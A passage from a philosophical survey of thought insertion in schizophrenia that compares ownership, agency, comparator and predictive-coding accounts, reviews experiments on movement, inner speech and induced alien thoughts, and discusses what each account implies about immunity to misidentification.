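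Some evidence suggests that patients can feel a difference of this general sort. *Thought Insertion without Thought* (Patel, 2024) cites an online forum post by someone who has both intrusive and inserted thoughts. The writer is unsure how they differ, except that the inserted ones "seem foreign or inserted and not from me". Since one person has both, the difference is probably not just that different people describe the same experience differently. "Not from me" fits Sousa and Swiney's account, but "foreign" would fit nearly every theory.

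### Endorsing a thought and knowing what one believes

Lisa Bortolotti and Matthew Broome accept that a missing sense of agency cannot be what sets inserted thoughts apart, since most ordinary thoughts also come without a sense of having been voluntarily produced. In 2009 they proposed that patients typically lack both ownership and authorship of inserted thoughts, though they use both words differently from Gallagher and Campbell. To own a thought, in their sense, a person has to ascribe it to herself, and finding it in her mind is not enough. To be its author, she has to endorse it, which she can show by giving reasons for it. For example, a man may believe that his train will be late without ever having deliberated about it, but he can give the snow as his reason if someone asks.

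Lack of endorsement does not distinguish Mary from Ruth. Ruth does not endorse the thought of hurting her child and could give no reasons for it, since it horrifies her. Bortolotti and Broome can correctly reply that Ruth ascribes the thought to herself and Mary does not, but that difference is what needs explaining. Patients also disown states for which nobody would expect such reasons, as one of Mellor's patients did with unhappiness.

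On a more generous reading, Ruth treats the thought as something she has to answer for. She argues with it, looks for evidence against it and asks what having it implies about her, while Mary feels no such responsibility for hers. This reading distinguishes the two women, but it replaces endorsement with something weaker. It may also reverse cause and effect, since Mary would have no reason to answer for a thought she already took to be someone else's.

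Immunity to misidentification still holds on this account. Bortolotti and Broome reject the assumption that people can ascribe to themselves every thought they know of in the first-person way. But Salje's preferred definition of immunity is compatible with Mary's case, in which she disclaims a thought of her own.

Jordi Fernández also thinks that patients lack a kind of commitment, but he explains it through a theory of how people know what they believe. In *Thought insertion and self-knowledge* (2010), he argues that people form beliefs about their own beliefs on the basis of the evidence for the original beliefs. He develops the theory in *Transparent Minds* (2013), where one example, given here with a little added detail, is a man who thinks that his wife is cheating on him.

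1. The man finds a hotel receipt in his wife's coat, which gives him grounds for believing that she is cheating.
2. On the same grounds, he comes to think that he believes she is cheating.
3. Because those grounds support the claim about his wife, he cannot treat it as an open question. He feels pressure to accept it.

Fernández suggests that patients do not feel this pressure because they have trouble attributing thoughts to themselves in this way. On this view, a patient experiences a thought in his mind as a mere piece of information, which may or may not be true. When he says that the thought is not his, he is trying to convey that it leaves open how things are in the world. This closely matches the description given by the man in case 68, who said that his thought "felt like a piece of information".

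Fernández's account concerns patients' own beliefs, so it has the surprising implication that Mary believes she is hurting her child, although she does not feel committed to that belief. Some mothers in her position may believe this, and one might look for signs of it in their behaviour, such as a reluctance to be alone with the child. But an account of beliefs does not obviously apply to Frith's patient, because "Kill God" is a command, and nobody can believe a command.

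Ruth's case raises a further problem, because her thought of hurting her child also comes without any pressure to accept that she will do it, at least on her better days. Fernández could answer that her thought is not a belief, so she has no reason to expect the pressure. But Mary cannot use that difference to tell which thoughts to disown. If people normally recognize a thought as one of their beliefs by this pressure, then a belief that comes without it should seem to Mary like an idle thought of her own. People have idle thoughts all day without wondering whose they are.

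Fernández's account is consistent with immunity to misidentification because it reinterprets the patient's denial. Mary's words sound like a claim about who is thinking, but she is trying to express her lack of commitment to the thought. She has therefore not misidentified the thinker, though she describes her experience in a very misleading way.

### Thinking as something a person is doing

Johannes Roessler thinks it is a mistake to look for what is wrong with a single thought, as the accounts so far do. According to *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis*, he draws on Gilbert Ryle's idea that people can know their own thoughts in two ways. They can eavesdrop on their inner speech and interpret it much as they would interpret somebody else's remarks. Or they can know what they are thinking because they are in the middle of thinking it, as a woman planning a dinner knows why the word "fennel"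 has just crossed her mind. Roessler argues that people nearly always know their thoughts in the second way, and are "alive to" them as steps in something they are doing. On his account, thought insertion happens when that awareness breaks down and a thought no longer makes sense as part of the activity.

Roessler can explain why Ruth owns her thought of hurting her child. She is anxious about the child, she checks the stairs and the kitchen knives, and the thought is an intelligible, if horrible, part of this worrying. It can be hers even if she did not bring it about and does not agree with it. Mary's thought is not part of anything she is doing. Rachel Gunn reaches a similar conclusion from patients' descriptions, arguing that inserted thoughts lack "personal ownership", the sense that a thought is consistent with one's unique experience and situation.

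The woman at the bus stop is a harder case for Roessler, because she owns the thought of her old holiday even though it may not be part of any train of thought she can identify. He could reply that daydreaming is also an activity, in which almost any thought may come next. But if an activity can be that loose, it is unclear why Mary's thought could not belong to one too.

On this account, the patient's report may not rest on ordinary introspection. If people usually know their thoughts by being engaged in thinking them, and Mary has lost that kind of knowledge of one thought, her remaining access to it is more like eavesdropping. It would then be unsurprising that she is wrong about who is thinking it, since eavesdroppers often mistake one speaker for another. Her mistake would not threaten the immunity thesis, because the thesis covers only what is known through introspection.

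Hoerl also treats thinking as an activity, but believes that patients have withdrawn from it. In the bead experiments, patients with schizophrenia decided early and readily changed their answers, in a rather uncoordinated way, when they saw more beads. Hoerl suggests that they never really made up their minds. An inserted thought would be like an answer to a question that the patient had not asked or had not answered himself.

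Hoerl draws on Richard Moran's idea that people usually find out what they believe by deciding what to believe. A juror who wonders whether she thinks the defendant is guilty reviews the evidence, and she can treat the result as her own opinion because she was trying to form one. According to Hoerl, a thought belongs to a person partly because of what she goes on to do with it, such as revising her other beliefs. Someone who has stopped taking this active interest in her thoughts may no longer understand certain thoughts as her own.

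Hoerl uses mental simulation, in which a person works out what someone else will think by imagining herself in his place, to argue that a thought's origin is not enough to explain the sense of authorship. A chess player, to add an illustration that is not Hoerl's, might predict her opponent's next move this way. Her own mind produces the thought "I'll take the bishop", using the same processes that produce her own plans, but she regards it as what he would think. Hoerl's argument is directed against Campbell, who had explained the sense of authorship by a mechanism that tracks how thoughts arise from a person's beliefs and desires. If that mechanism is at work both when the player plans and when she simulates her opponent, it cannot explain how she knows which thoughts are hers. Hoerl adds that if the mechanism broke down, one would expect a patient to complain that a thought was irrelevant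 or made no sense, and that it is not clear why he should wonder whose it was.

On Hoerl's account, Ruth and Mary are almost opposites. Ruth can never settle whether she might hurt her child. She keeps returning to the question, but it is hers to consider. Mary experiences "You're hurting your child" as a conclusion she had no part in reaching. Hoerl's account describes this contrast better than the others do. Its weakness is that a general withdrawal from reasoning ought to affect all of a patient's thoughts, whereas most patients have ordinary thoughts of their own even during an episode.

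Hoerl and Fernández also disagree about how patients experience inserted thoughts. Fernández holds that the patient experiences the question of whether the thought is true as open, while Hoerl holds that the patient experiences it as already settled. The report of the man in case 68 could support either view. He called the thought a piece of information, but he also said that it felt logical and fitted with what he suspected. Asking patients whether they believe their inserted thoughts would help, since the stock examples don't include this information.

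Hoerl doubts that Stephens and Graham can maintain that patients still recognise inserted thoughts as events in their own mental history, but he does not conclude that patients pick out the wrong thinker. If Mary no longer sees the point of identifying anyone, including herself, as the person a thought belongs to, she has not misidentified anyone, so her case is not a counterexample to immunity to misidentification.

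### Thoughts from nowhere

Martin and Pacherie reject the assumption that ownership is intact. They argue that its defenders conflate the claim that anyone who introspects a thought experiences it as occurring in her own mind with the claim that anyone who experiences a thought in this way also experiences it as hers. They take thought insertion as evidence against the second claim, because patients find thoughts in their own minds that do not feel like theirs. They also cite thought broadcast as evidence that a thought can feel like one's own without feeling as if it is in one's mind, since those patients feel their thoughts leaving their heads and still regard them as their own. This example is less clear than they suggest, because a thought that escapes must first have been inside, and a patient could feel that it was in her mind and in other people's minds as well.

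Martin and Pacherie's own proposal starts from the causes of thoughts. A man sees a bird through the window and thinks, "Yet another pigeon!" If the window had been dirty, he might have wondered whether it was a blackbird, and if he had been in an unusually good mood, he might have thought that pigeons were not so ugly. Perception, mood, memory, background knowledge and the previous thought all help determine what a person thinks next. Martin and Pacherie suggest that the mind normally connects each thought with the factors that led to it. This makes the presence of the thought feel natural, even if the person doesn't notice the connection being made.

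In Martin and Pacherie's main example, a woman is exercising at the gym when she suddenly thinks that she must not forget her laptop for the evening's meeting. The thought has nothing to do with what she was thinking before, so it stands out. But it does not feel strange, because her mind has connected it with her memory of the meeting, or with a glimpse of the laptop through the locker-room door. The connection has this effect even if she cannot remember the glimpse. Without it, the thought would seem to come out of nowhere. They claim that this kind of causal coherence is necessary and sufficient for the sense of ownership.

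Martin and Pacherie support the proposal with evidence that people with schizophrenia have trouble combining information with its context. In a 1980 experiment by Place and Gilmore, participants counted between two and six briefly shown lines, which either all ran in the same direction or were a mix of horizontal and vertical. Patients counted less well than healthy participants when the lines were uniform, but better when they were mixed. The second result is stronger evidence, because general slowness or inattention would not have given the patients an advantage. They seem to have been less inclined to group the lines, which helps when the grouping is misleading. Other studies that Martin and Pacherie cite found similar difficulties with sentences, memory and other people's intentions. None of these experiments tested whether patients connect their thoughts with the causes of those thoughts,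 so that part of the proposal remains a hypothesis.

On this account, Ruth's thought is connected with the bath she is running or the worry she had a moment ago, whereas Mary's thought is connected with nothing. The account can explain the woman in case 89, because a thought with ordinary content could still lack its usual connections. It also allows for patients who cannot name an author. But the connecting happens outside awareness, so it is hard to check, and we risk simply assuming that it succeeded wherever a person owns a thought. Gallagher faced a similar complaint about anticipation. Here, at least, an experimenter could look for the missing step, for instance by prompting thoughts with cues and testing whether patients who disown more of their thoughts are worse at connecting them with the cues.

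Billon raises a more basic objection to any account of this type. He thinks a thought could seem to be mine whatever its relations to my other mental states. A woman might find a thought inexplicable, out of character and beyond her control, and still experience it as hers. If so, getting from "this came from nowhere" to "this is not mine" requires some further step. Billon tries to avoid relying on such relations by proposing that inserted thoughts are not conscious in the usual sense.

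In *Thought insertion as a disownership symptom*, Michelle Maiese (2015) builds on Martin and Pacherie's proposal by adding emotion and the body. She argues that Stephens and Graham overlooked the possibility that a patient could experience a thought without a sense of ownership, and she points to other symptoms of schizophrenia in which people feel alienated from their bodies or the world around them. In her view, the process that connects thoughts with their context depends on "affective framing", the way a person's feelings and bodily states make some things matter more than others. When this framing weakens, patients lose their grip on their sensations and thoughts, and some thoughts come to seem inserted. Maiese therefore recommends exploring treatments that work through the body.

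Ruth illustrates Maiese's account, because the thought of hurting her child grips her completely. On that account, Mary should be less gripped by her thought. This is compatible with many patients finding inserted thoughts very distressing, because they could be distressed by the intrusion and comparatively unmoved by what the thought is about. The account gives a reason to ask patients separately about the intrusion and the content. It also explains more than thought insertion, but that breadth makes it harder to say why one patient disowns a thought while another feels detached from her hands.

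If either Martin and Pacherie or Maiese are right, Mary can introspect a thought without any sense that it is hers. That counts against Shoemaker's supposed tautology. But as with Bortolotti and Broome's account, immunity would fail only on the stricter definition that Salje rejects.

### Whether ownership or agency goes first

Seeger doubts that Martin and Pacherie disagree with the standard approach as much as they think. When its defenders say that the sense of ownership is intact, they mean that the patient experiences the thought as part of his own stream of consciousness, which Martin and Pacherie never deny. When Martin and Pacherie say that ownership is lost, they mean that the thought feels fragmented and out of place, which the defenders do not deny. Seeger also thinks that Martin and Pacherie's positive view strongly resembles Sousa and Swiney's, since on both views patients do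 not experience themselves as the causal source of the thought.

He is largely right about the words, but the two sides still disagree about what causes what. Martin and Pacherie hold that the sense of agency disappears because the sense of ownership has already gone. They cite a study of healthy people by Kalckert and Ehrsson, in which participants had a stronger sense of agency over a body part when they also felt it was theirs, but having a sense of agency did not strengthen their sense of ownership. Gallagher (2015), in *Relations Between Agency and Ownership in the Case of Schizophrenic Thought Insertion*, argues the opposite. He says his critics use a "more demanding" notion of ownership, and that ownership in this sense ultimately depends on the sense of agency. On his account, a patient may judge that a thought is not hers because it already feels alien, and it feels alien because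 the sense of agency is missing.

Influenced thinking counts against Gallagher's view that the demanding kind of ownership depends on the sense of agency, because people who feel that someone else is controlling their thoughts do not disown them. Gallagher could use Sousa and Swiney's distinction to reply that these patients still feel that they are generating the thoughts. The study of body parts does not settle the matter in Martin and Pacherie's favour, because a hand is there to be owned whether or not anyone moves it, and the same may not be true of a thought.

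### How other people come into it

A thought can seem to come from nowhere without seeming to come from Chris. The accounts so far do little to explain why patients so often suspect another person. In a 2015 paper that *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* introduces, Pablo López-Silva argued that the thought's content is part of the explanation. He treats thought insertion as a delusion and asks what could lead someone to come to believe that a thought has been inserted. Mary's case suggests how content might matter. "You're hurting your child" is an accusation, which people are used to hearing from others, and its wording allows for a speaker other than Mary.

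López-Silva (2024), in *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion*, compares two models of how the delusion arises. On an endorsement model, the patient experiences the thought as somebody else's and accepts that experience as accurate. (Bortolotti and Broome had a different kind of endorsement in mind, that of the thought itself.) On an explanationist model, the experience is less specific, perhaps only a sense that something is odd about the thought, and the patient explains it by attributing the thought to another person. López-Silva suggests that the solution may lie between the two.

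Explanationist and endorsement models differ on how other people enter into the symptom. On an explanationist model, Mary's relations with others matter only when she looks for an explanation, and she might settle on her mother-in-law, who has always criticised her. On an endorsement model, someone else is part of the experience from the start. Gallagher and Trigg (2016) give a reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Agency and anxiety*, they argue that the senses of agency and ownership depend on a person's physical and social surroundings as well as on brain processes, and that the subjective and intersubjective sides of these experiences cannot be understood separately. If they are right, Mary's sense of which thoughts are hers may have depended on how other people treated her long before she blamed any of them for a thought.

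The reports favour López-Silva's middle position. The woman in case 89 said she had the feeling that the thought was somebody else's, which fits an endorsement model. The woman with the thoughts about death was sure only that they were not hers, and Elyn Saks attributed her ideas to a row of houses. Their accounts fit an explanationist model better, as do those of the many patients who, according to Humpston and Broome, are uncertain at first and become convinced later, if at all.

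## How self-monitoring could fail for thoughts, and the experimental evidence

Frith, whose patient attributed the thought "Kill God" to Chris, looked for the cause of such reports in how the brain controls movement. The brain keeps track of the movements it initiates. Frith proposed that it keeps track of thoughts in the same way, and that a thought seems alien when this tracking fails.

The idea began with a puzzle about vision. When people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts, yet the room seems to stay still. In 1950 Roger Sperry, and independently Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, suggested that the brain sends the visual system a copy of each command to the eye muscles, which lets it allow for the shift. Langland-Hassan (2008), in *Fractured Phenomenologies*, describes a simple test of this. If you close one eye and press lightly on the lid of the other, the room seems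 to wobble, because your finger moves the eye without a command to the eye muscles.

### Reaching for a cup

Later researchers extended the idea to the limbs. In Gallagher's 2000 version, a woman reaching for a cup goes through the following steps, most of them unconsciously.

1. She intends to pick up the cup.
2. Her brain works out a path for the arm and a grip for the fingers, and sends a command to the muscles.
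3. It also sends a copy of the command, the efference copy, to a process known as a forward model.
4. The forward model predicts the movement that the command will produce.
5. A forward comparator checks the prediction against her intention, so that the brain can correct the command at once if the two differ.
6. Her arm moves, and feedback arrives from her eyes, muscles and joints.
7. A feedback comparator checks the actual movement against her intention.

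The early check explains how people can correct a reach within 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is too fast to rely on feedback.

Gallagher attributes the woman's sense of agency to a match at the forward comparator and her sense of ownership to a match at the feedback comparator. If only the forward comparator fails, she feels her arm moving but does not feel that she is moving it, even when it does exactly what she intended. Patients with delusions of control describe this experience.

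The explanation of ownership is less convincing. When someone pushes a man from behind, his movement matches no intention of his, but he still feels that he is the one moving. Feedback from the body may be enough for a sense of ownership, without any comparison with an intention.

Other versions of the model instead derive the sense of agency from a match between predicted and actual feedback. When the two match, the brain attenuates the feedback (turns it down), and the person feels that she made the movement. When they don't, she feels the movement at full strength. Attenuation would explain why most people cannot tickle themselves. Vicente (2014), in *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, complains that supporters of the model have never made clear whether attenuation helps produce the sense of agency or a lack of attenuation merely produces a sense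 of passivity.

### From movements to thoughts

Irwin Feinberg suggested in 1978 that the brain might monitor thinking in a similar way, and Frith developed the idea in 1992. In Pickard's reconstruction of Frith's model, unconscious processes issue instructions for a thought and send a copy to a central monitor. When the thought appears, the monitor checks it against the copy. If the copy never arrived, the monitor has no record of the instructions, and the thought seems alien. Frith wrote that it is "as if each thought has a label on it saying 'mine'".

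Campbell adopted the model in his 1999 paper, whose title describes thinking as a motor process. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he called it "the simplest theory which has any prospect of explaining the sense of agency". The model is economical because a single kind of fault would explain delusions of control, hallucinated voices and inserted thoughts.

That economy depends on thinking being a kind of action. Vicente points out that some psychologists apply the model to thought because they assume thinking is an action, while some philosophers argue that thinking is an action because the model seems to apply to it. This reasoning is circular, so neither group can rely on the other for support.

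### What the monitor would have to compare

The woman's intention to pick up the cup is clearly different from the movement of her arm. But an intention to think that the garden looks nice already seems to contain the thought. And if an intention is itself a thought, it needs an earlier intention to produce it, which needs another, and so on.

Pickard replies that intentions are lasting states, like beliefs, and not passing thoughts. She adds that the instructions in Frith's model are no more intentions than the brain's commands to the fingers are. This stops the regress, but it means that the monitor checks only whether a thought came from an instruction in the person's own brain, not whether the person meant to have it.

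With that change, the model can deal with thoughts that people never intended, such as Langland-Hassan's example of a song fragment stuck in someone's head. Pickard suggests that the brain issues instructions for idle thoughts too, so the monitor would have a record of the song. People with thought insertion would then be missing something close to Sousa and Swiney's sense of causally generating a thought. But the model now requires an instruction for every stray tune and daydream, and the main reason to believe in these instructions is that the model requires them. Pickard herself finds the model implausible, although she defends it on these points.

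It is also unclear why the brain would need such a monitor. People have to distinguish their own movements from movements around them, or they would think the room had moved whenever they turned their heads. But all the thoughts that a person introspects come from her own brain, so there are no outside thoughts to distinguish them from. Gallagher raised this problem in his 2004 critique. Vicente suggests, as a partial answer, that the brain might monitor silent speech because it already monitors speech aloud.

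Vicente thinks the most pressing problem is specifying what the monitor compares with what. When someone reaches for a cup, the brain can predict how the arm will move and how the movement will feel. A thought, however, does not move through space and need not feel like anything in particular. Frith came to accept this objection. According to *Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance*, he conceded in 2012 that thought insertion still had no plausible explanation of this general kind. He called this ironic because he had first proposed the comparator theory to explain that symptom.

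Even if the monitor worked as Frith first proposed, its failure would explain only why "Kill God" seemed strange to his patient, not why the patient attributed the thought to Chris. Stephens and Graham made this criticism and added that Frith had not distinguished inserted thoughts from influenced ones. Gallagher thought their objections were serious but did not go deep enough. He concluded that even if comparators explain delusions of control, they cannot explain thought insertion.

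Frith could say, as Pickard does, that the patient attributes the thought to Chris only at a later stage of reasoning. Pickard cites evidence that patients with schizophrenia tend to hold other people responsible for events. But according to Vicente, many patients understand that a brain malfunction is the best explanation, and the thoughts still feel as if the FBI or aliens had inserted them. If that is right, at least some patients feel that another person is involved, rather than just concluding it.

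### Inner speech

The model is more plausible for thoughts that people put into silent words. A woman who says "I must buy bread" in her head may issue much the same commands as she would to say it aloud, and her brain can predict what the words will be like. *A primer on corollary discharges* cites evidence that a signal from the motor cortex precedes inner speech, as it does speech aloud. If inserted thoughts are pieces of inner speech, the monitor has a prediction to compare them with.

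On the standard explanation, hallucinated voices result from a failure of self-monitoring. The brain normally predicts inner speech and dampens it, which is why it sounds faint. When the prediction fails, the brain doesn't dampen the speech, and the person hears a voice. One could then treat inserted thoughts as the same phenomenon. Langland-Hassan defended a view of this kind in 2008, but later came to doubt that thought insertion involves a distinctive experience.

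He also proposed a simpler mechanism, in which the brain learns which sensations follow a command and deletes them without using a comparator, as an editing machine could cut every third frame from a film without examining the frames. The brain must still have some sensation to delete, so the proposal applies to silent words but not to thoughts without words or images.

In a 1996 survey by Nayani and David, which Langland-Hassan cites, 46 of 100 patients who heard voices also reported thought insertion as an experience distinct from the voices. Vicente argues that if the two are distinct, this creates a dilemma for the model. Inserted thoughts are usually silent, like ordinary inner speech. If inner speech is faint because the brain has predicted it correctly, the brain must also have predicted the inserted thought correctly, so the thought should seem to be the patient's own. Supporters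 could say instead that inner speech is faint for some other reason, perhaps because it is only a simulation of speech. But then they lose their explanation of why a failed prediction would make inner speech sound like a voice.

The self-monitoring explanation of voices also has problems. Robyn Langdon and colleagues compared patients who heard voices with healthy people and found that the two groups used inner speech about equally often. The patients' voices did not resemble their inner speech in speed, volume, or whether they addressed the patient as "you". Patients also answered their voices in inner speech, and it would be odd for monitoring to fail for only one side of the conversation. These findings rest on people's descriptions of their own inner speech, which may not be very accurate, but they count against the idea that a voice is just louder inner speech.

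Vicente also objects that a broken monitor should make ordinary thoughts seem alien as easily as bizarre ones, whereas inserted thoughts are usually bizarre. A psychiatrist he consulted said that their content was not like going to buy some bread. But Sterzer and his colleagues interviewed a man whose inserted thought was almost that ordinary. It seemed to him that someone else was in the supermarket thinking, "I will now buy bananas", and then the thought was in his own head. He was bothered by the constant interruptions rather than the thought's content. His case weakens the objection somewhat, though the model's defenders must still explain why the monitor failed for this thought and not for others.

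### Thoughts that come as a surprise

Sterzer and colleagues give up the comparison between thoughts and actions. They begin with predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will tell it and revises its predictions when they turn out wrong. How far it revises them depends on precision, or roughly how reliable it takes each source of information to be. In the simplest case, the rule is:

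revised estimate = prediction + weight × (evidence − prediction)

The weight given to a departure from the prediction is the precision of the evidence divided by the combined precision of the evidence and the prediction, so a departure counts for more when the prediction is less precise. Suppose a traveller expects her suitcase to be 10 kilograms and the scales show 16. If she trusts her guess and the scales equally, the difference gets a weight of one half and she settles on 13. If she trusts her guess only a third as much as the scales, it gets a weight of three quarters and she settles on 14.5.

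Sterzer and colleagues apply this to the course of a person's thinking. Someone who has just seen a photograph of Ada is likely to think of Ada next, and the brain predicts this from the context, whether or not the person notices. They suggest that in psychosis such predictions are too imprecise, so a thought produces a large error signal and stands out as surprising and important. The patient then explains the surprise by supposing that someone else inserted the thought. The proposal offers a possible brain mechanism for Martin and Pacherie's idea of thoughts from nowhere. It doesn't require people to intend their thoughts, because the brain can predict a thought without the person deciding to think it.

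The paper also draws on forgotten work from the 1920s, when psychiatrists in Heidelberg took mescaline to experience something like psychosis. One of them, Willy Mayer-Gross, concluded that inserted thoughts differ from others in "becoming sensory", so that the person receives them rather as he would a sight or a sound. Like Parrott in 2017, Sterzer and colleagues therefore think that an inserted thought has something added to it, and doubt that it merely lacks a feeling of being one's own.

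Their evidence comes mostly from vision. A patch of medium contrast normally looks fainter when a high-contrast pattern surrounds it, but several studies found that the surroundings affect patients with schizophrenia less, so they judge the patch more accurately. This suggests that they use context less. In another study, patients whose perception depended less on what they had just seen had more severe delusions. As far as Sterzer and colleagues know, though, none of the studies of visual context examined thought insertion, and they say that testing their hypothesis directly will require new experiments.

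The wider evidence on predictions is also mixed. *From Computation to the First-Person* (Humpston, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports that many experiments indicate that patients with schizophrenia give too little weight to their predictions, while others indicate that they give them too much. It suggests that predictions might be weak at one level of the brain's processing and strong at another, or that patients have trouble adjusting how much weight they give them. Either could be true, but a theory that allows for both results is hard to refute until someone says in advance which level a given symptom depends on.

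Unbidden thoughts are a problem for this account too. The woman who suddenly remembered her laptop at the gym was surprised by the thought but did not disown it. Sterzer and colleagues answer that only inserted thoughts have the abnormal kind of salience, but this just restates the difference between inserted and unbidden thoughts unless someone can measure that salience independently.

They also argue that abnormal salience is enough to explain why patients attribute thoughts to someone else, because a completely unexpected thought resembles an interruption by another speaker. But they then suggest that patients may already be inclined towards bizarre explanations, or may perceive the thought as alien from the start, and they would need neither suggestion if salience were enough.

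### Experiments on movement

The best-known evidence for faulty monitoring concerns movement. In 1989 Frith and John Done tested how patients corrected their mistakes in a video game. Patients who felt that something was controlling them could correct a wrong movement when they saw its result, but they were worse than other patients at correcting it quickly without seeing it. Gallagher took such findings to mean that the forward comparator had failed while the feedback comparator still worked. His account of agency requires this pattern, and he notes that it occurs in patients with thought insertion as well as in those with delusions of control.

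Studies of touch test whether the brain weakens sensations it has predicted. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues asked people to rate a touch on the palm that either they or an experimenter produced. Healthy people felt their own touch less strongly. As Langland-Hassan reports, patients with schizophrenia rated the two touches as equally strong. The researchers grouped patients who heard voices with patients who had passivity experiences, such as delusions of control, so the result does not link the equal ratings to any single symptom. Langland-Hassan also cites a 2005 study by Lindner and colleagues, in which patients with delusions of influence were more likely to attribute the visual effects of their own eye movements to the world around them.

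These experiments give the comparator model good support as an explanation of delusions of control, but none of them measured how people monitor their thoughts. A patient may have both a movement problem and inserted thoughts because one mechanism produces both, or because the illness affects many processes at once.

### Experiments on inner speech

Brain recordings provide evidence that bears more directly on thought. When people speak, their auditory cortex responds less to their own voice than to the same sound from a loudspeaker, and this reduction is smaller in patients with schizophrenia. Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon looked for a similar effect in inner speech by asking people to say things like "That was really stupid" silently while sounds played. Healthy people's brains responded less to the sounds during inner speech than during listening alone, but patients' brains showed no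 such reduction. However, the patients might have paid less attention, and nobody could tell exactly when participants had silently said the words.

Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, designed a task to avoid both problems. Participants in Sydney and Hong Kong watched a line move across a screen. At the moment it reached a mark, they silently said "ba" or "bi", and headphones played one of the two syllables. In other trials they only listened. Scalp electrodes measured the N1, a response that peaks roughly a tenth of a second after a sound and is larger for louder sounds. The table compares the size of the N1 when participants silently spoke with its size when they only listened.

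| Group | People | Silent syllable matched the sound | Silent syllable differed from the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy participants | 43 | Smaller | No significant change |
| Patients currently hearing voices | 55 | Larger | No significant change |
| Patients not currently hearing voices | 44 | No significant change | Smaller |

The patients must have been doing the task, since otherwise their responses would have been the same in every condition. The reversal in those who heard voices was not quite what the researchers predicted. They expected these patients only to lack the usual reduction, and patients without current voices to respond like healthy people. If the brain failed to predict a matching sound, that would explain why its response was not reduced, but not why it increased. Whitford and colleagues suggest that a separate process boosts the brain's response to sounds that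 match a patient's inner speech, and that this might lead the patient to confuse the two.

There are other reasons for caution. Patients with more severe voices tended to show a larger boost, but the correlation across the 99 patients was weak, at about 0.22. Among patients who were not currently hearing voices, those who had heard them in the past did not differ significantly from those with no record of them. The N1 was also a response to a real sound in the headphones, so applying the result to hearing one's own silent words as a voice is still an inference.

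The task may have measured expectation rather than inner speech, since a person who prepares to say "ba" may come to expect "ba", and that expectation alone might reduce the response. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 70 healthy students in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*. The students saw a syllable on the screen and remembered it, but were not told to say it silently. The N1 did not differ significantly between sounds that matched the syllable and sounds that did not, and any difference was in the opposite direction from the inner-speech effect. Keeping a syllable in mind is therefore not enough to produce the effect, which makes it more likely that inner speech involves a prediction of its own sound.

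These experiments are on voices, and the 2025 study did not compare patients who had inserted thoughts with patients who did not. The size of the N1 effects was also not significantly related to the severity of patients' delusions. The results show that the brain can treat silent words somewhat like spoken ones, which Frith's theory requires, but they do not show that it monitors thoughts like the one about the bananas, which may not have been in words until the patient described it.

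### Inducing alien thoughts in volunteers

Two groups of researchers have tried to make healthy people experience their own thoughts as alien. Eamonn Walsh and colleagues worked with volunteers who responded strongly to hypnosis. In a 2014 study, the volunteers completed sentences in writing after hypnotic suggestions about either the thought of what to write or the hand movement. Depending on the suggestion, they reported less control and ownership of the thought than of the movement, or the reverse. In a brain-scanning study the following year, suggestions of inserted thoughts and of alien movement both reduced activity in the left supplementary motor area, which helps prepare actions.

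This work tested both thoughts and movements, and both involved a change in the same motor area, which fits the idea that they have something in common. But the volunteers' experience began with what the hypnotist told them. Evidently, a belief or expectation can alter how a thought seems without a lasting fault in self-monitoring, which gives some support to the view that delusional beliefs shape the experience of thought insertion.

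In 2016, Jay Olson and colleagues used deception instead of hypnosis, telling 60 volunteers that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was a sham, and the researchers used magic tricks to make it seem to work. Volunteers chose numbers while the machine appeared either to guess their choices or to cause them. When they believed the machine was influencing them, they felt less control over their choices and took longer to make them. Some described an unknown source that drew them towards particular numbers.

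This experiment does concern thoughts, but its main result was a loss of control. A person can feel that a machine is steering her choice of a number and still regard the choice as hers, so the experiment is a better model of influenced thinking than of thought insertion. In both lines of research, the experimenters also supplied the outside influence, whereas Frith's patient came up with Chris on his own.

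### What a mechanism would imply about immunity

Gallagher suggested in 2000 that a theory like Frith's might explain immunity to misidentification as well as its apparent failure. If a broken mechanism leads patients to disown their thoughts, the same mechanism, when it works, might protect everyone else from misidentification.

On Coliva's view, self-monitoring cannot explain immunity to misidentification, because that immunity is logical and does not depend on any mechanism. A working monitor would explain why healthy people so rarely disown their thoughts, but not why they cannot introspect someone else's thought and mistake it for their own.

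Suppose researchers confirmed Frith's model in every detail and found that his patient's monitor had lost its record of the order for the thought "Kill God". The missing record might mislead the patient about where the thought came from, but he would still have produced it. He would be disclaiming a thought of his own, which Salje's preferred definition of immunity allows. A fault in his monitor could not give him introspective access to one of Chris's thoughts.

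The discovery would also leave open the dispute between Campbell and Coliva over whether producing a thought is part of owning it, because it would explain a loss they both already accept.

The details of the mechanism could also show what the patient's denial rests on. If thoughts normally carry something like Frith's label, and people are aware of it by introspection, a missing label could mislead the patient within introspection itself. That would help Campbell answer the objection that the patient only infers who the author is. If Sterzer and colleagues are right, introspection presents the patient with a surprising thought, and he usually has to infer that it came from someone else. The immunity thesis would then not cover his mistake, because the mistake would not rest on introspection alone.

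## Whether an inserted thought is an ordinary conscious thought

Frith, Campbell, Coliva and Gallagher all assume that when Frith's patient reports the thought "Kill God", he is consciously thinking it, much as he thinks his ordinary thoughts. Campbell relied on this assumption when he wrote that patients are right about which thoughts they have. Patel calls the core of the assumption "realism". He finds it in theories that explain thought insertion by a missing sense of agency or ownership, and in theories such as Parrott's, on which inserted thoughts have a feature that ordinary thoughts lack.

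The case against both claims depends on inserted thoughts being ordinary conscious thoughts. Immunity to misidentification covers what people know about their current mental states by introspection, and defenders of for-me-ness attribute it to conscious experiences. If the patient perceives "Kill God" without thinking it, if the thought is unconscious, or if no such thought occurs, his report may fall outside both claims.

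### Perceiving a thought

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson (2015) point out in *Thought Insertion Clarified* that the stock reports leave it unclear what seems alien to the patient. Frith's patient may feel that Chris is thinking inside the patient's mind, or he may only come across what Chris has thought. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson favour the second reading. On their account, the patient experiences the words "Kill God" in an unfamiliar way that lies between thinking and perceiving. The words seem to come from elsewhere, as a sound does, but otherwise resemble the content of a thought.

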